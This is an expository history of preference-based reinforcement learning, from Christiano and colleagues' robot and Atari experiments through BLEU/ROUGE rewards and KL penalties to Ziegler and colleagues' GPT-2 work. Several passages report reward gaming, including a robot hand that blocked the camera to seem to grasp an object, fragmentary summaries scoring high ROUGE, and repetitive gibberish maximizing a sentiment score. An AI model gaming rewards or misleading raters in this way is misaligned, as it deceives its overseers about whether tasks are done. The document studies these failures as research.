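The reward model gives a reward r̂ to each time step. To predict which clip a person will prefer, the program adds up the rewards in each clip and puts the two sums into the Bradley-Terry formula. Training minimizes

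loss = −Σ [ μ₁ log P(clip 1 preferred) + μ₂ log P(clip 2 preferred) ]

where μ₁ and μ₂ are 1 and 0 if the person chose clip 1, and 0.5 each for a tie. The program discards pairs that the person couldn't judge. A person never says which moment in a clip was good, so the model has to work this out from many clips that overlap in what they show. If a clip has 25 steps and each step earns 0.04 more than the steps of its rival, the difference adds up to one point, or a 73% chance that a person prefers it.

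People sometimes press the wrong key, even when the choice is obvious. Under the plain formula, a wrong answer on a pair with a ten-point gap adds 10 to the loss, so a few slips could distort the model. Christiano and colleagues assumed that 10% of answers are random, which changes each predicted probability P to 0.9P + 0.05. This keeps every predicted probability at or above 5%, so no single answer can add more than about 3 to the loss.

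The reward model was an ensemble of three networks, each trained on its own random sample of the comparisons. The program normalized each network's output separately, then averaged them. To choose which pairs to show people, it drew ten times as many as it needed and kept those on which the networks disagreed most.

Comparisons do not determine the zero point of the reward, so the program shifted the predicted rewards to an average of zero and scaled them to a fixed spread. The researchers also stopped episodes from ending early when a robot fell over or a player lost a life, because an early ending would have given the agent information about the task. Fixing the length also kept the undetermined zero point from causing problems, as in Knox and Stone's continuing task.

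### What people taught the agents

On eight simulated robot tasks, agents trained with 700 comparisons came close to agents trained on the true reward. Comparisons from people were between half as useful and just as useful as those from a program that knew the true reward. On one task, which involved a four-legged robot called Ant, people's comparisons worked better than the program's because their instructions told them to prefer an upright robot, which turned out to be good guidance. The human results come from one run per task, and one of the researchers supplied the feedback for two of the eight tasks.

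The seven Atari games were harder, even with 5,500 human comparisons each. The agents trained for 50 million steps, of which people saw about half of one per cent. Results varied by game:

- In Pong and BeamRider, 3,300 comparisons from the program were enough to match or come close to training on the game's score.
- In Space Invaders and Breakout, agents improved with the program's comparisons but never reached that level.
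- In the driving game Enduro, human feedback beat training on the score with a similar algorithm. Random exploration seldom gets the car past another one, but people rewarded any progress towards overtaking.
- In Qbert, the agent trained on human feedback never got past the first level, possibly because short clips of the game are confusing.

On most games, human comparisons were as good as the program's or slightly worse. Christiano and colleagues suggest that they were sometimes worse because raters made mistakes, disagreed with one another and worked at uneven rates, which left too many of their judgements covering the same stage of play.

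The researchers also taught behaviours that had no existing reward. A one-legged simulated robot learned to do backflips from 900 comparisons, which took one of them less than an hour. In that time the robot had about 70 hours of simulated experience, according to OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017). Writing a reward function by hand took two hours and gave a less elegant jump. With about 1,300 comparisons, an Enduro agent learned to stay level with other cars instead of overtaking them.

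In one failure, a robot that was supposed to grasp an object instead put its hand between the object and the camera, so that it only appeared to the rater to be holding the object. More comparisons from the same camera angle would probably have reinforced this behaviour. OpenAI fixed the problem by adding thick white lines to the picture to help people judge depth.

### Removing one part at a time

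Christiano and colleagues removed parts of their method one by one to see which mattered, training on comparisons from the program. The most striking failure came when they collected all the comparisons at the start of training. On Pong, this sometimes produced an agent that avoided losing points but didn't try to score, which led to endless rallies. As the policy improves, it reaches situations that the early comparisons didn't cover. The reward model had learned only part of the true reward, and the agent maximized that part. Leike, Martic and Legg (2017), in *Learning through human feedback*, add that the model can overestimate the reward in situations where it has had no feedback, which draws the agent towards them. If comparisons continued during training, a person would soon see an endless rally and prefer a clip in which the agent scores.

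Choosing the pairs of clips on which the networks' predictions differed most gave mixed results, and in some tasks it did worse than choosing pairs at random. Predictions can differ because a human's answer would improve the networks, but also because the clips are odd or unimportant.

Replacing clips with single frames made each comparison much less useful in the robot tasks. Longer clips gave more information per comparison but less per frame. People needed some time just to understand what they were looking at, so the time they took grew in proportion to the clip's length only once clips were long enough. The researchers therefore chose roughly the shortest clips in that range.

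They also trained a reward model on each clip's true total reward instead of on comparisons. In the robot tasks, comparisons worked much better, probably because the size of the rewards varied so much that the exact totals were hard to predict. On Atari, where the program had reduced every reward to roughly its sign, neither method was consistently better. Because the totals were exact, this test did not measure how consistently people give scores. *Pref-GUIDE* provides some evidence on this from human raters. When the feedback was good, turning one person's live scores into comparisons worked better than fitting a model to the scores directly. Combining comparisons from several people's models by vote worked best in every condition.

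### Control tasks since 2017

Later work has not settled how to choose comparisons. *B-Pref* (Lee, Smith and colleagues, 2021) is a set of test tasks with simulated raters who make mistakes, skip questions or remember mainly the end of a clip. *Sample-Efficient Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Dynamics Aware Rewards* (2024) reports that choosing pairs by ensemble disagreement reliably gave the best policies in those tests. *UBP2* (2026) also uses an ensemble, and ranks pairs by the average prediction plus the amount of disagreement. But *LEMUR* (Adikari, Peng and colleagues, 2026) draws pairs at random and reports only a modest gain from choosing them by uncertainty. Its agent first explores widely without feedback, so even a random pair is likely to show two different behaviours. Wilson's random pairs on Mountain Car lacked that variety, which may explain why choosing helped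 so much there. *AERO* (2026) applies selection by disagreement to language models. After generating a first response to a prompt, it compares that response with the one for which an ensemble disagrees most about which of the two is better.

Most experiments still use a program as the rater. *SENIOR* (2025) and *Residual Reward Models* (2025) both do so in simulation, because a program is fast and gives a known standard to measure against. Where researchers have compared the two kinds of rater, human comparisons led to only slightly worse results on average. *Video-Based Optimal Transport for Feedback-Efficient Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports an average score of 75.5 with human comparisons and 78.6 with a program's, over seven sets of recorded robot behaviour. The gap was larger on one walking task, where the score was 90.8 with human comparisons and 108.1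 with a program's.

Wrong judgements harm training more than a shortage of judgements does. In Lee and colleagues' tests, agents often did poorly even when the simulated rater was wrong only 10% of the time. *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip* (2026) varied the raters and the number of comparisons on a walking task. With two reliable raters and three who answered at random, agents did poorly when trained on 500 to 1,000 comparisons but well on 3,000 to 5,000, because random errors average out. More comparisons didn't help as much when most of the feedback came from raters who deliberately gave the wrong answer.

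Other researchers ask people for reasons as well as choices. In *Reason-guided Human Reward Modeling for Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, Nayak, Shaik and colleagues (2026) collected 350 comparisons of simulated off-road drives and had people tick reasons such as "safe clearance". They added the learned reward to a programmed one. When the learned reward had a low weight, training on both reasons and choices, with a penalty that kept the rewards small and smooth, raised the success rate from 66.7% to 78.3%. At a higher weight, the success rate was 81.7% with the penalty alone and 73.3% with reasons added, so the reasons may not have helped much.

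Some recent systems use no explicit human comparisons. *MAPL* (2026) trains walking robots on the preferences of several pretrained models, each of which evaluates one aspect of movement, such as speed or stability. In *OHP-RL* (2026), a person intervenes when a real robot arm makes a mistake, and the program treats each intervention as a preference. Researchers still use Mountain Car as a first test. *A State Augmentation based approach to Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Verma and Kambhampati, 2023) trained a reward model for it from screen images, using 1,000 comparisons made by a program.

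### What a move to text would have to replace

The 2017 system depended on judgements that took a few seconds. Reading two 375-word answers at 240 words a minute takes about three minutes. At that rate, 5,500 comparisons would take almost 290 hours, whereas the Atari raters needed about five hours per game. Cutting the answers into clips wouldn't help much, because whether a sentence is right can depend on what comes before it.

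The agents also started from random behaviour. In the robot tasks, a quarter of the comparisons showed an untrained policy. A person can still see that one flailing robot has moved further to the right than another, but can't find a similar difference between random strings of tokens. Even in control tasks, random starts waste comparisons. PEBBLE, a method that Lee and colleagues tested, first trains the policy without human feedback to reach as many different states as it can, so that the first clips people compare already show varied behaviour.

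Finally, simulated experience was cheap. Christiano and colleagues estimated that an Atari run cost about $25 for computing and $36 for five hours of labour at the US minimum wage. Appending a token to a text takes almost no computation, but choosing the token takes a full pass through a language model far larger than the networks that played Atari. At one token per step, fifty million steps would amount to 100,000 responses of 500 tokens each. The simulators also came with a true reward, hidden from the agent, that showed the researchers when the reward model had gone wrong. The backflip had no such reward, and neither would most writing tasks, so people had to judge the results from the videos or the text alone.

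## 2015–2019: Reinforcement learning on text before reward models

Translation and news summarization did have a rough substitute for the simulator's hidden score. People had already written many translations and summaries, and a program could measure how closely a system's output matched them. From 2015, researchers used these measurements as rewards.

*Sequence Level Training with Recurrent Neural Networks* (Ranzato, Chopra and colleagues, 2015) tried to fix a mismatch between how text-generating networks were trained and how they were used. The usual training method takes a sentence written by a person and, at each position, adjusts the network to make the person's next word more probable. The preceding words always come from the person during training, but in use the network has to continue from its own words. A single mistake therefore puts it in a situation that training never covered,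 and more mistakes follow. The paper called this *exposure bias*. It also objected that training scored one word at a time, whereas evaluators scored the whole output.

One remedy was to feed the network some of its own words during training but keep the person's sentence as the target. This can train the network to make mistakes. Suppose the person wrote "I took a long walk" and the network has produced "I took a walk". The person's fifth word is "walk", so training pushes the network to write "walk" again. A policy gradient avoids this because it needs only a score for the complete sentence, not a target word for each position.

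Researchers used two scores as rewards. *BLEU*, for translation, takes the shares of an output's one-, two-, three- and four-word sequences that also occur in a human translation, averages the four shares, and lowers the result if the output is too short. *ROUGE* measures the overlap between a summary and one written by a person. ROUGE-2, one version, is the share of the two-word sequences in the person's summary that also occur in the system's. Both scores usually run from 0 to 100.

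### From imitation to reinforcement

Ranzato and colleagues called their method MIXER. It starts with ordinary imitation and hands over to reinforcement learning a few words at a time, beginning at the end of the sentence. For translation from German to English, the best schedule was as follows:

1. For 25 passes through the data, the network imitates the human translations word by word.
2. For the next 5 passes, it imitates everything except the last three words. It writes those itself, and a policy gradient updates it according to the BLEU score.
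3. For another 5 passes it writes the last six words, then the last nine, and so on until reinforcement learning covers the sentence.

In the second step, a person has written the opening, so the network explores only three choices. The program also predicts the score from the network's internal state and subtracts this prediction from the actual score. The update then depends on the difference, called the advantage.

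The researchers also tested MIXER on writing headlines from the first sentence of a news article and on captioning photographs.

| Task and score | Imitation only | Imitation with some of the network's own words as input | MIXER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Headlines, ROUGE-2 | 13.01 | 12.18 | 16.22 |
| Translation, BLEU | 17.74 | 20.12 | 20.73 |
| Captions, BLEU | 27.8 | 28.16 | 29.16 |

In translation, training the network on its own words without any reward produced most of MIXER's improvement. In headline generation, the same training lowered the score, so MIXER's gain there seems to come from the reward.

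The network learned to do well on the particular score it was trained on. With plain imitation, its headlines had a BLEU score of 8.16. Training on BLEU raised this to 9.32, while training on ROUGE-2 lowered it to 5.80.

### Why exploration from scratch fails

Ranzato and colleagues never got reinforcement learning to work from a random start, because a random policy almost never produces a particular phrase. A policy that chooses uniformly among GPT-2's 50,257 tokens produces a given ten-token phrase about once in 10⁴⁷ tries, while a pretrained model that gives each token in the phrase a probability of 0.3 produces it about once in 170,000.

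In its basic form, BLEU is zero for any output that shares no four-word sequence with the human translation. Random text therefore almost always scores zero, which makes the advantages and the policy gradient zero too. Failed runs in Mountain Car also all score the same, but there a programmer can add a reward for height on the slope. Nobody has a comparable measure of how close a random string of words is to being a sentence.

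Most text is less predictable than the phrase in the example. On one of the datasets, a trained network was as uncertain at each step as if it were choosing among 50 equally likely words, compared with about 10,000 for an untrained one. Sampling still works because many translations get part of the score, so the network doesn't have to find one particular phrase. Once two samples differ in score, the policy gradient can make the better one more likely.

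### Higher scores and worse summaries

A good score did not guarantee that people liked the text. *A Deep Reinforced Model for Abstractive Summarization* (Paulus, Xiong and Socher, 2017) compared three ways of training networks to summarise news articles. The first network only imitated human summaries. The second started from the first and trained further on a ROUGE reward alone. The third combined that reward with continued imitation. For 100 articles, five people rated each network's summary from 1 to 10.

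| Training | ROUGE-1 | Readability | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation | 38.30 | 6.76 | 7.14 |
| Reward alone | 41.16 | 4.18 | 6.32 |
| Reward and imitation | 39.87 | 7.04 | 7.45 |

Training on the reward alone gave the highest ROUGE score and the least readable summaries. One summary, of an article about a motor race, ended in fragments such as "Lewis Hamilton has. In 11 races." but still scored 50.00, while the imitating network's summary scored 41.58. ROUGE counts matching words, which can appear in fragments as well as in full sentences. When Paulus and colleagues used ROUGE-2 as the reward instead, nearly every summary reached the maximum length, and many stopped mid-sentence.

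Continued imitation kept the sentences whole because it penalizes the network for giving low probability to the words people wrote, but it did not make the summaries accurate. The combined method's summary of the same article mentions "the 11 races in Bahrain", although the eleven races took place over several months. The raters scored only readability and relevance, so the experiment provides little evidence of how often such errors occurred.

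Translation had a similar problem. According to the survey *Neural Machine Translation* (2019), Wu and colleagues reported in 2016 that reinforcement learning raised their system's BLEU score but that human evaluation showed no matching improvement. The survey adds that gains were hard to repeat on stronger systems.

### Ratings from people

If the automatic score was the problem, people could supply the reward themselves. It was unclear whether a network could learn from ratings that were coarse and inconsistent. Nguyen, Daumé and Boyd-Graber (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning for Bandit Neural Machine Translation with Simulated Human Feedback*, tested this without recruiting anyone. They took a BLEU score for each sentence and distorted it in three ways:

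- Rounding imitated a scale with few steps. With six or more steps the network improved as much as with exact scores, and even a choice between 0 and 1 gave some improvement.
- Random noise imitated disagreement. The researchers matched it to real ratings of 7,200 translations, in which a translation averaging 50 out of 100 could easily receive anything from 20 to 80. This much noise cut the improvement by about 30%.
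- Raising the score to a power imitated harsh or generous raters. It did little harm until the raters became extremely harsh. With a power of 4, a score of 0.3 shrinks to 0.008, which leaves little difference between a mediocre translation and a terrible one.

The network received only one score per translation, so training had to estimate how much each word contributed to it. A second network, the *value network*, predicted the final score from each partial translation, and the training program used the actual score minus the predicted score as the advantage. An earlier design estimated a value for every possible next word and failed. Nguyen and colleagues point out that such estimates are often too high for words that the policy rarely tries.

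In the German experiment, the program scored about 167,000 translations. Without noise in the scores, BLEU on unseen sentences rose by 1.82 points, slightly more than the 1.48 points from imitating human translations of the same sentences. In the Chinese experiment, imitation did better. Few projects could pay people for that many ratings, so a practical system also had to learn from far fewer.

A system that translated product titles for online shopping had already failed to improve when trained on 148,000 star ratings from real customers. Kreutzer, Uyheng and Riezler (2018) suspected that the ratings were unreliable, and studied how best to collect them in *Reliability and Learnability of Human Bandit Feedback for Sequence-to-Sequence Reinforcement Learning*. Sixteen people rated 800 translations on a five-point scale, and fourteen others compared the same translations in 400 pairs, picking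 the better one or declaring no preference. Some items appeared twice to test whether raters agreed with themselves.

The researchers measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. Agreement between people was low for both methods, at 0.23 for ratings and 0.24 for comparisons. Adjusting for each person's habit of rating high or low raised agreement on ratings to 0.28. People agreed with their own earlier judgments more when comparing translations (0.51) than when rating them (0.40), but with so few raters the difference was not statistically significant. Raters found comparisons hard when the two translations were similar or equally bad, and ratings hard when they had to weigh different kinds of error against each other.

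Kreutzer and colleagues then trained a small network to predict the ratings, and another that used the Bradley-Terry formula to predict the comparisons. Each network supplied rewards for a translation system that had trained on other kinds of text and had to translate TED talks. The system's BLEU score rose from 27.0 to 28.1 with predicted ratings and to 27.8 with predicted comparisons. Training directly on the 800 ratings, without a network to extend them to new translations, raised it only to 27.5.

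Comparisons had done better in the 2017 robot experiments, but the reward totals there varied far more than ratings on a five-point scale can. The text result is also small. Four-fifths of the predicting networks' training batches came from other text with automatic scores, and the researchers measured the final translations only by automatic scores. Predicted human ratings did almost as well as predicted BLEU scores for the same 800 translations, which gave a score of 28.2, so inconsistency among the human ratings was not the main obstacle. With unlimited exact scores, the system reached 32.5.

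During this training, the translation system sampled mostly from its more probable words. This was meant to keep its translations similar to those the predicting network had learned from, because the predicted rewards might be meaningless for unfamiliar translations.

### Staying near a pretrained model

Earlier systems had used pretraining only as a starting point, which reinforcement learning could then overwrite. Natasha Jaques and her colleagues made closeness to the pretrained model part of the objective, first for melodies in *Sequence Tutor* (Jaques, Gu and colleagues, 2016). They trained a network to predict the next note in 30,000 songs, froze one copy of it, and trained another copy with rewards for following rules of music theory. A KL penalty reduced the second copy's reward when its note probabilities differed from the frozen copy's.

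In the original network's output, 63% of notes belonged to excessive repetitions. After training with the penalty, almost none did, and listeners preferred the new melodies. A network trained without the frozen copy followed the rules but lost what it had learned from the songs. The frozen copy gave that network's notes an average probability of about 0.026, roughly what it would give notes picked at random from the 38 possible actions.

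The penalty was less effective when the researchers trained a network to write chemical formulas for drug-like molecules. The network learned to earn reward by writing a single nitrogen atom or a long chain of carbon atoms, and the researchers had to add rules against both. Even then it tended to write simple molecules, and one measure of drug quality fell from 0.678 to 0.417. Carbon is very common in real formulas, so the frozen copy gave additional carbon a high probability and the penalty for writing it was small. A policy can therefore exploit a faulty reward while staying close to a pretrained model, if the outputs that exploit the reward are already likely under that model.

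Three years later, Jaques, Ghandeharioun and colleagues (2019) applied the method to conversation in *Way Off-Policy Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning of Implicit Human Preferences in Dialog*. They had 14,232 exchanges between people and more than 40 chatbots, and computed rewards from features of the text, such as cheerful replies, long conversations and the number of times a person typed "ha". They also rewarded the chatbot for asking questions. It trained only on the stored exchanges, so if it overestimated the value of a strange sentence, it couldn't correct the estimate by trying the sentence on someone.

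Without the penalty, the chatbot asked a question at every turn, such as "where did you say to me?", and always used the maximum of 30 tokens. With the penalty, it produced realistic sentences and became more polite and cheerful. People rated five qualities, each on a seven-point scale, and their ratings totaled 14.0 to 14.7 for the versions with the penalty and 10.6 to 11.9 for the others.

Those comparisons are all between chatbots trained by reinforcement learning. The penalized versions drew more positive reactions from people than the pretrained model did, but no better ratings for quality. Jaques and colleagues blamed the rewards, which left out much of what makes a conversation good. People could also vote on the chatbot's individual replies, but few did, and a chatbot trained on the votes did worse than one trained on the mood of what people wrote back.

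### Whether the reward causes the improvement

By 2019 many researchers had reported gains from reinforcement learning on text. Choshen, Fox and colleagues (2019), in *On the Weaknesses of Reinforcement Learning for Neural Machine Translation*, suspected that much of the gain was unrelated to the reward. They trained a German-to-English system with a BLEU-based reward, and its score rose from 30.31 to 30.73. When they instead gave every output a reward of 1, regardless of quality, the score rose almost as much, to 30.72.

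A constant reward can change a policy because each update raises the probability of whatever the policy happened to sample. Suppose a model gives one word a probability of 70% and another 30%, with one adjustable preference for each and a step size of 1. If it samples the first word and receives a reward of 1, that word's probability rises to 81%. If it samples the second and receives the same reward, the first word's probability falls to 37%. The changes in the preferences cancel on average, but the first word gains seven times out of ten, and each gain makes it more likely to be sampled again. Choshen and colleagues call the result *peakiness*, and a model's outputs can score better just because it picks unlikely words less often.

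They also simulated the choice of a single token from a list of 30,715, starting from the probabilities of a real translation model. The reward was 2 for the best token, 1 for the ten tokens that were initially most likely, and 0 for all others. Within 100,000 updates, the best token reached first place only if it had started in second. When it started below fourth, its probability hardly changed even after a million updates. In about half the cases where the real system did not put the right token first, that token ranked fourth or lower. These results suggest that reinforcement learning could correct few errors unless the right token already ranked near the top.

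The simulation leaves out the way a real network shares its weights, so that an update in one sentence also changes the probabilities in others. The translation experiment had a different limitation, which Kiegeland and Kreutzer (2021), in *Revisiting the Weaknesses of Reinforcement Learning for Neural Machine Translation*, brought out. Its reinforcement learning used the same kind of text as its pretraining, so there was little left to learn. They repeated the comparison on TED talks with two systems, one pretrained on such talks and one pretrained on other text. These are the BLEU scores:

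| Further training | Pretrained on talks | Pretrained on other text |
|---|---|---|
| None | 34.12 | 20.35 |
| Constant reward | 34.13 | 20.35 |
| BLEU reward | 34.24 | 22.62 |
| BLEU reward minus its running average | 34.40 | 24.53 |
| BLEU reward, five samples per sentence weighed against each other | 34.68 | 27.08 |

The real reward improved the system that had never trained on talks by up to 6.7 points. The constant reward sharpened that system's probabilities more than any other method but did not improve its translations, so sharper probabilities can't explain the gains. Subtracting the average reward helped because it let updates push the system away from poor translations as well as towards good ones. More varied sampling also moved more correct tokens out of the lowest ranks.

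Kiegeland and Kreutzer's reply answers the claim that the reward is irrelevant, but they agree that all these methods depend on pretraining and would fail from a random start. They also computed their rewards by comparing outputs with human translations, which gives more consistent rewards than human ratings do.

The dispute returned in 2025, over much larger language models that had learned to solve mathematics and programming problems with rewards from automatic checks. In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?*, Yue, Chen and colleagues let models try each problem many times. This can reveal abilities that a single attempt would usually miss, since a model with a 1% chance of solving a problem has a 92% chance of solving it at least once in 256 attempts. The trained models did better on one attempt, but the original models solved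 more problems when given enough attempts. This suggests that training had made some solutions the original models could already find more likely, and had lost some rarer ones. By contrast, *ProRL*, published by researchers at Nvidia a few weeks later, reported that after longer training on more varied tasks, its model solved some problems that the original had failed at every attempt.

Such tests cannot fully distinguish a new ability from one the original model already had but was very unlikely to show. A solution with a one-in-a-million chance per attempt has only about a 0.03% chance of appearing in 256 attempts. In practice the original model can't solve that problem, although in principle reinforcement learning would only have to raise an existing probability.

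## 2019: The first language models trained on human preferences

By 2019, researchers had tried pretraining, learned rewards and a KL penalty on text, but seldom together and only with small networks. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, combined all three. They worked at OpenAI, and one of them was Christiano, the first author of the 2017 paper on Atari games and simulated robots. They used a version of GPT-2 with 774 million weights and trained it as follows:

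1. GPT-2 writes four responses to each prompt, and a person picks the best.
2. A reward model trains on these choices.
3. A copy of GPT-2, the policy, writes two million responses and learns to earn high scores from the reward model without drifting far from the original. The updates use PPO (proximal policy optimisation), a policy-gradient method that limits how far each update can move the policy.
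4. In some runs, people also judge responses from the current policy, and the reward model trains again on the larger collection.

In two style tasks, the policy continued a passage from a book with 24 tokens, which had to be positive and happy in one task and vividly descriptive in the other. In two summary tasks, it summarized a news article from the CNN/Daily Mail collection or a post from Reddit in up to 75 tokens. The Reddit collection is called TL;DR, for "too long; didn't read", because posters had added short summaries under that label.

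### A reward model that can read

Position and velocity describe Mountain Car completely, so Knox and Stone could choose features by hand and fit a weight to each. Text has no comparable list of features. *Better Rewards Yield Better Summaries* (Böhm, Gao and colleagues, 2019) gives an example of an error that a scoring program has to detect. An article reported that the boxer Manny Pacquiao had promised to be on time after his opponent, Floyd Mayweather, was late for a workout, but a system's summary said Mayweather made the promise. Counting words can't reveal the error because both names and the promise appear in the article.

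Böhm and colleagues used rank correlation to measure how well different programs could predict the ratings that five people gave each of 2,500 summaries. A rank correlation of 1 means the program puts the summaries in the same order as the raters, and 0 means the two orders are unrelated.

| Source of the score | Needs a human-written summary | Rank correlation with ratings |
|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-1 | yes | 0.290 |
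| ROUGE-2 | yes | 0.259 |
| Hand-made features | no | 0.175 |
| Best network without BERT | no | 0.396 |
| Network on top of BERT | no | 0.505 |

BERT is a language network that Google had pretrained on a large amount of text. A design that used BERT only to measure how similar sentences were scored just 0.325, so pretraining alone did not guarantee a good score. The best network received BERT's full representation of the article and the summary. Böhm and colleagues left BERT's weights unchanged because they had so few ratings.

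Ziegler and colleagues built the reward model from GPT-2. GPT-2's last layer turns 1,280 numbers, which represent the text so far, into a probability for every token. They replaced this layer with one that combines the numbers into a weighted sum, which is the score. The new layer started with random weights, but the rest of the network already encoded much of what the text meant. They then trained the network on people's choices, passing through the data only once because more passes might have overfitted such a small dataset.

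With four responses to choose from, the Bradley-Terry formula becomes

P(response b is the best) = exp(r(b)) / [ exp(r(1)) + exp(r(2)) + exp(r(3)) + exp(r(4)) ]

If all four scores are equal, each response has a 25% chance. If one score is one point higher than each of the other three, that response has a 48% chance. Showing four responses instead of two lets a labeller compare more responses after reading the prompt once.

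The researchers then shifted and scaled the scores so that those for the original model's responses had an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. They also tried using one network as both policy and reward model, which would have saved computation, but never got it to work. The policy trained on two million responses and the reward model on at most 60,000 human choices. To train alongside the policy, the reward model would have had to go through its data many times, and would have overfitted.

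### The objective and its optimum

A policy that maximized the reward model's score alone would soon stop writing English. Ziegler and colleagues therefore adopted the KL penalty that Jaques had used for melodies and conversation. For a prompt x, a response y, a policy π and a frozen reference model ρ, the objective is to maximize

E[ r(x, y) ] − β KL(π ‖ ρ), where KL(π ‖ ρ) = E[ log( π(y|x) / ρ(y|x) ) ]

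Both averages are over responses sampled from the policy, and β sets the strength of the penalty. In practice, the program subtracts β log(π/ρ) from the score of each sampled response. If a response is 50 times as likely under the policy as under the reference model, the logarithm is 3.9, so with β = 0.1 the response loses 0.39 points. A response that is less likely under the policy than under the reference model gains points.

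We can work out exactly which policy is best. For a single prompt, the objective is

J(π) = Σ π(y) [ r(y) − β log( π(y) / ρ(y) ) ]

Since r(y) equals β log exp(r(y)/β), the reward can move inside the logarithm:

J(π) = −β Σ π(y) log[ π(y) / ( ρ(y) exp(r(y)/β) ) ]

The denominator has almost the form of a probability, except that its values over all responses add up to some number Z instead of 1. Dividing by Z gives a proper policy, π*:

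π*(y) = ρ(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z

In terms of π*, the objective becomes

J(π) = β log Z − β KL(π ‖ π*)

The first term does not depend on π. A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two policies are identical, so the best policy is π*. Under π*, each response's probability is its probability under the reference model multiplied by exp(r/β), rescaled so that the probabilities add up to 1. *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) uses the same identity to describe this kind of reinforcement learning as fitting a policy to a fixed target.

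Suppose a prompt has three possible responses. The reference model gives them probabilities of 0.70, 0.29 and 0.01, and their rewards are 0, 1 and 5. With β = 1, the multipliers, exp(reward/β), are 1, 2.72 and 148.4. Multiplying the probabilities by these gives 0.70, 0.79 and 1.48, and dividing by their total of 2.97 gives new probabilities of 0.24, 0.27 and 0.50. With β = 5, the multipliers are only 1, 1.22 and 2.72, and the policy hardly changes.

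| Policy | Response A (reward 0) | Response B (reward 1) | Response C (reward 5) | Average reward | KL from reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.70 | 0.29 | 0.01 | 0.34 | 0 |
| Optimum, β = 5 | 0.65 | 0.33 | 0.03 | 0.45 | 0.01 |
| Optimum, β = 1 | 0.24 | 0.27 | 0.50 | 2.76 | 1.67 |
| Optimum, β = 0.5 | 0.003 | 0.010 | 0.987 | 4.95 | 4.48 |

At the optimum, the reward minus the penalty is the same for every response. With β = 1, response A has a reward of 0 and gains 1.09 because it has become less likely. B has a reward of 1 and gains 0.09, and C has a reward of 5 and loses 3.91. All three total 1.09, so every advantage is zero, and so is the policy gradient.

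Adding a constant to all the rewards changes nothing, because the rescaling removes it. Doubling every reward has the same effect as halving β, so normalizing the scores gives a particular β a more consistent effect across reward models. If the reference model gives a response zero probability, that probability stays at zero however high the reward.

*Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) interprets the formula as a form of Bayesian updating. The reference model is the prior belief about what to write, and exp(r/β) serves as the evidence. The formula is the same whether the reward comes from human preferences or from a program that checks answers.

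Z is a sum over every possible response, so nobody can calculate it for real text. Ziegler and colleagues therefore had to approach the optimum by sampling and policy gradients. Later researchers rearranged the formula into a loss that needs no sampling during training.

### What the penalty is for

Ziegler and colleagues gave three reasons for the penalty. It keeps the policy's responses varied, similar to those the reward model learned from, and coherent and on topic. The style tasks relied on the penalty for coherence and relevance because the labellers judged only style.

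The effect on variety follows from splitting the penalty into two parts, as *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) does:

−KL(π ‖ ρ) = entropy of π + E[ log ρ(y|x) ]

Entropy measures how widely a policy spreads its probability. Reinforcement learning researchers had long rewarded entropy to keep agents exploring. The second part is high when the policy writes text to which the reference model assigns high probability.

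In an experiment with an automatic sentiment score, an entropy bonus was not enough to keep the policy's text coherent. Without any penalty, the policy answered different prompts with the same string, which began "These These These sound flowed instantly". The scoring program gave this string a 99.97% probability of being positive. With only an entropy bonus, the policy produced more varied gibberish and scored just as high. An agent that explores at random in Mountain Car still obeys the laws of motion, but no comparable rule keeps a string of tokens grammatical, so the reference model has to provide that constraint.

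### Adjusting β during training

A fixed β had an inconvenient side effect. Runs that differed only in their random starting conditions ended up at quite different distances from the reference model, which made them hard to compare. For the style tasks, Ziegler and colleagues instead chose a target for the KL divergence and let a controller adjust β:

error = (measured KL − target KL) / target KL, limited to between −0.2 and 0.2

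new β = old β × (1 + 0.1 × error)

If the target is 10 and the measured divergence is 11, the error is 0.1 and β rises by 1%. If the measured divergence is 15, the error is 0.5, which the limit reduces to 0.2, and β rises by 2%. The higher β then reduces the divergence. At 2% per update, β takes about 35 updates to double, so one unusual batch of responses can't change it much.

The target divergences were 10 for positive continuations and 6 for descriptive ones. A divergence of 10 means the policy typically makes its responses about e¹⁰, or 22,000, times as likely as the reference model does. Over 24 tokens, this is a factor of about 1.5 per token. For summaries, the researchers fixed β at 0.1 for news articles and 0.03 for Reddit posts.

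### Style from 5,000 choices

Ziegler and colleagues first tested the method with a program instead of human labellers. The program rated each set of four continuations with a classifier trained on Amazon reviews and always chose the most positive one. After training on 20,000 to 60,000 of these choices, a smaller GPT-2 with 124 million weights did nearly as well as when it was trained directly on the classifier's score.

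Because the true reward was known, they could also compare the policy with the optimum. To estimate the optimum's average reward, they drew many continuations from the reference model and averaged their rewards, weighting each by exp(r/β). After training on two million continuations, the policy was still well short of the optimum, but longer training closed most of the gap. This check was practical only for small divergences from the reference model, because at larger ones the best continuations are too rare to find by sampling from it.

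People then made the choices. The table shows how often labellers preferred continuations from a policy trained on 5,000 choices, all collected before training. Three labellers voted on each of the 1,024 passages in each comparison.

| Compared with | Positive | Descriptive |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 without this training | 88% | 86% |
| A policy trained on the review classifier | 77% | not tested |
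| A policy trained on 20,000 choices | 48% | 47% |
| A policy trained on 5,000 choices collected during training | 50% | 48% |

Training with the review classifier worked less well than training on human choices, perhaps because a cheerful passage in a novel is not much like a favourable product review. Collecting choices beyond the first 5,000 made no clear difference. Earlier work had shown that a network trained only to predict text could learn to recognize sentiment from very few labelled examples, so the reward model may have had little left to learn. The labellers who compared the policies came from the same workforce that had supplied the training data, so their votes show that the policies had learned what these labellers liked, not necessarily what the researchers wanted.

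### Summaries that copy

In the summary tasks, the labellers and the researchers did want different things. Using 60,000 choices, the policy earned the following preference rates:

| Compared with | TL;DR | CNN/Daily Mail |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 without this training | 96% | 91% |
| GPT-2 trained to imitate human summaries | 97% | 80% |
| Imitation followed by the same reinforcement learning | 80% | 74% |
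| The human summaries | 96% | 84% |
| The first three sentences of the text | 45% | 40% |

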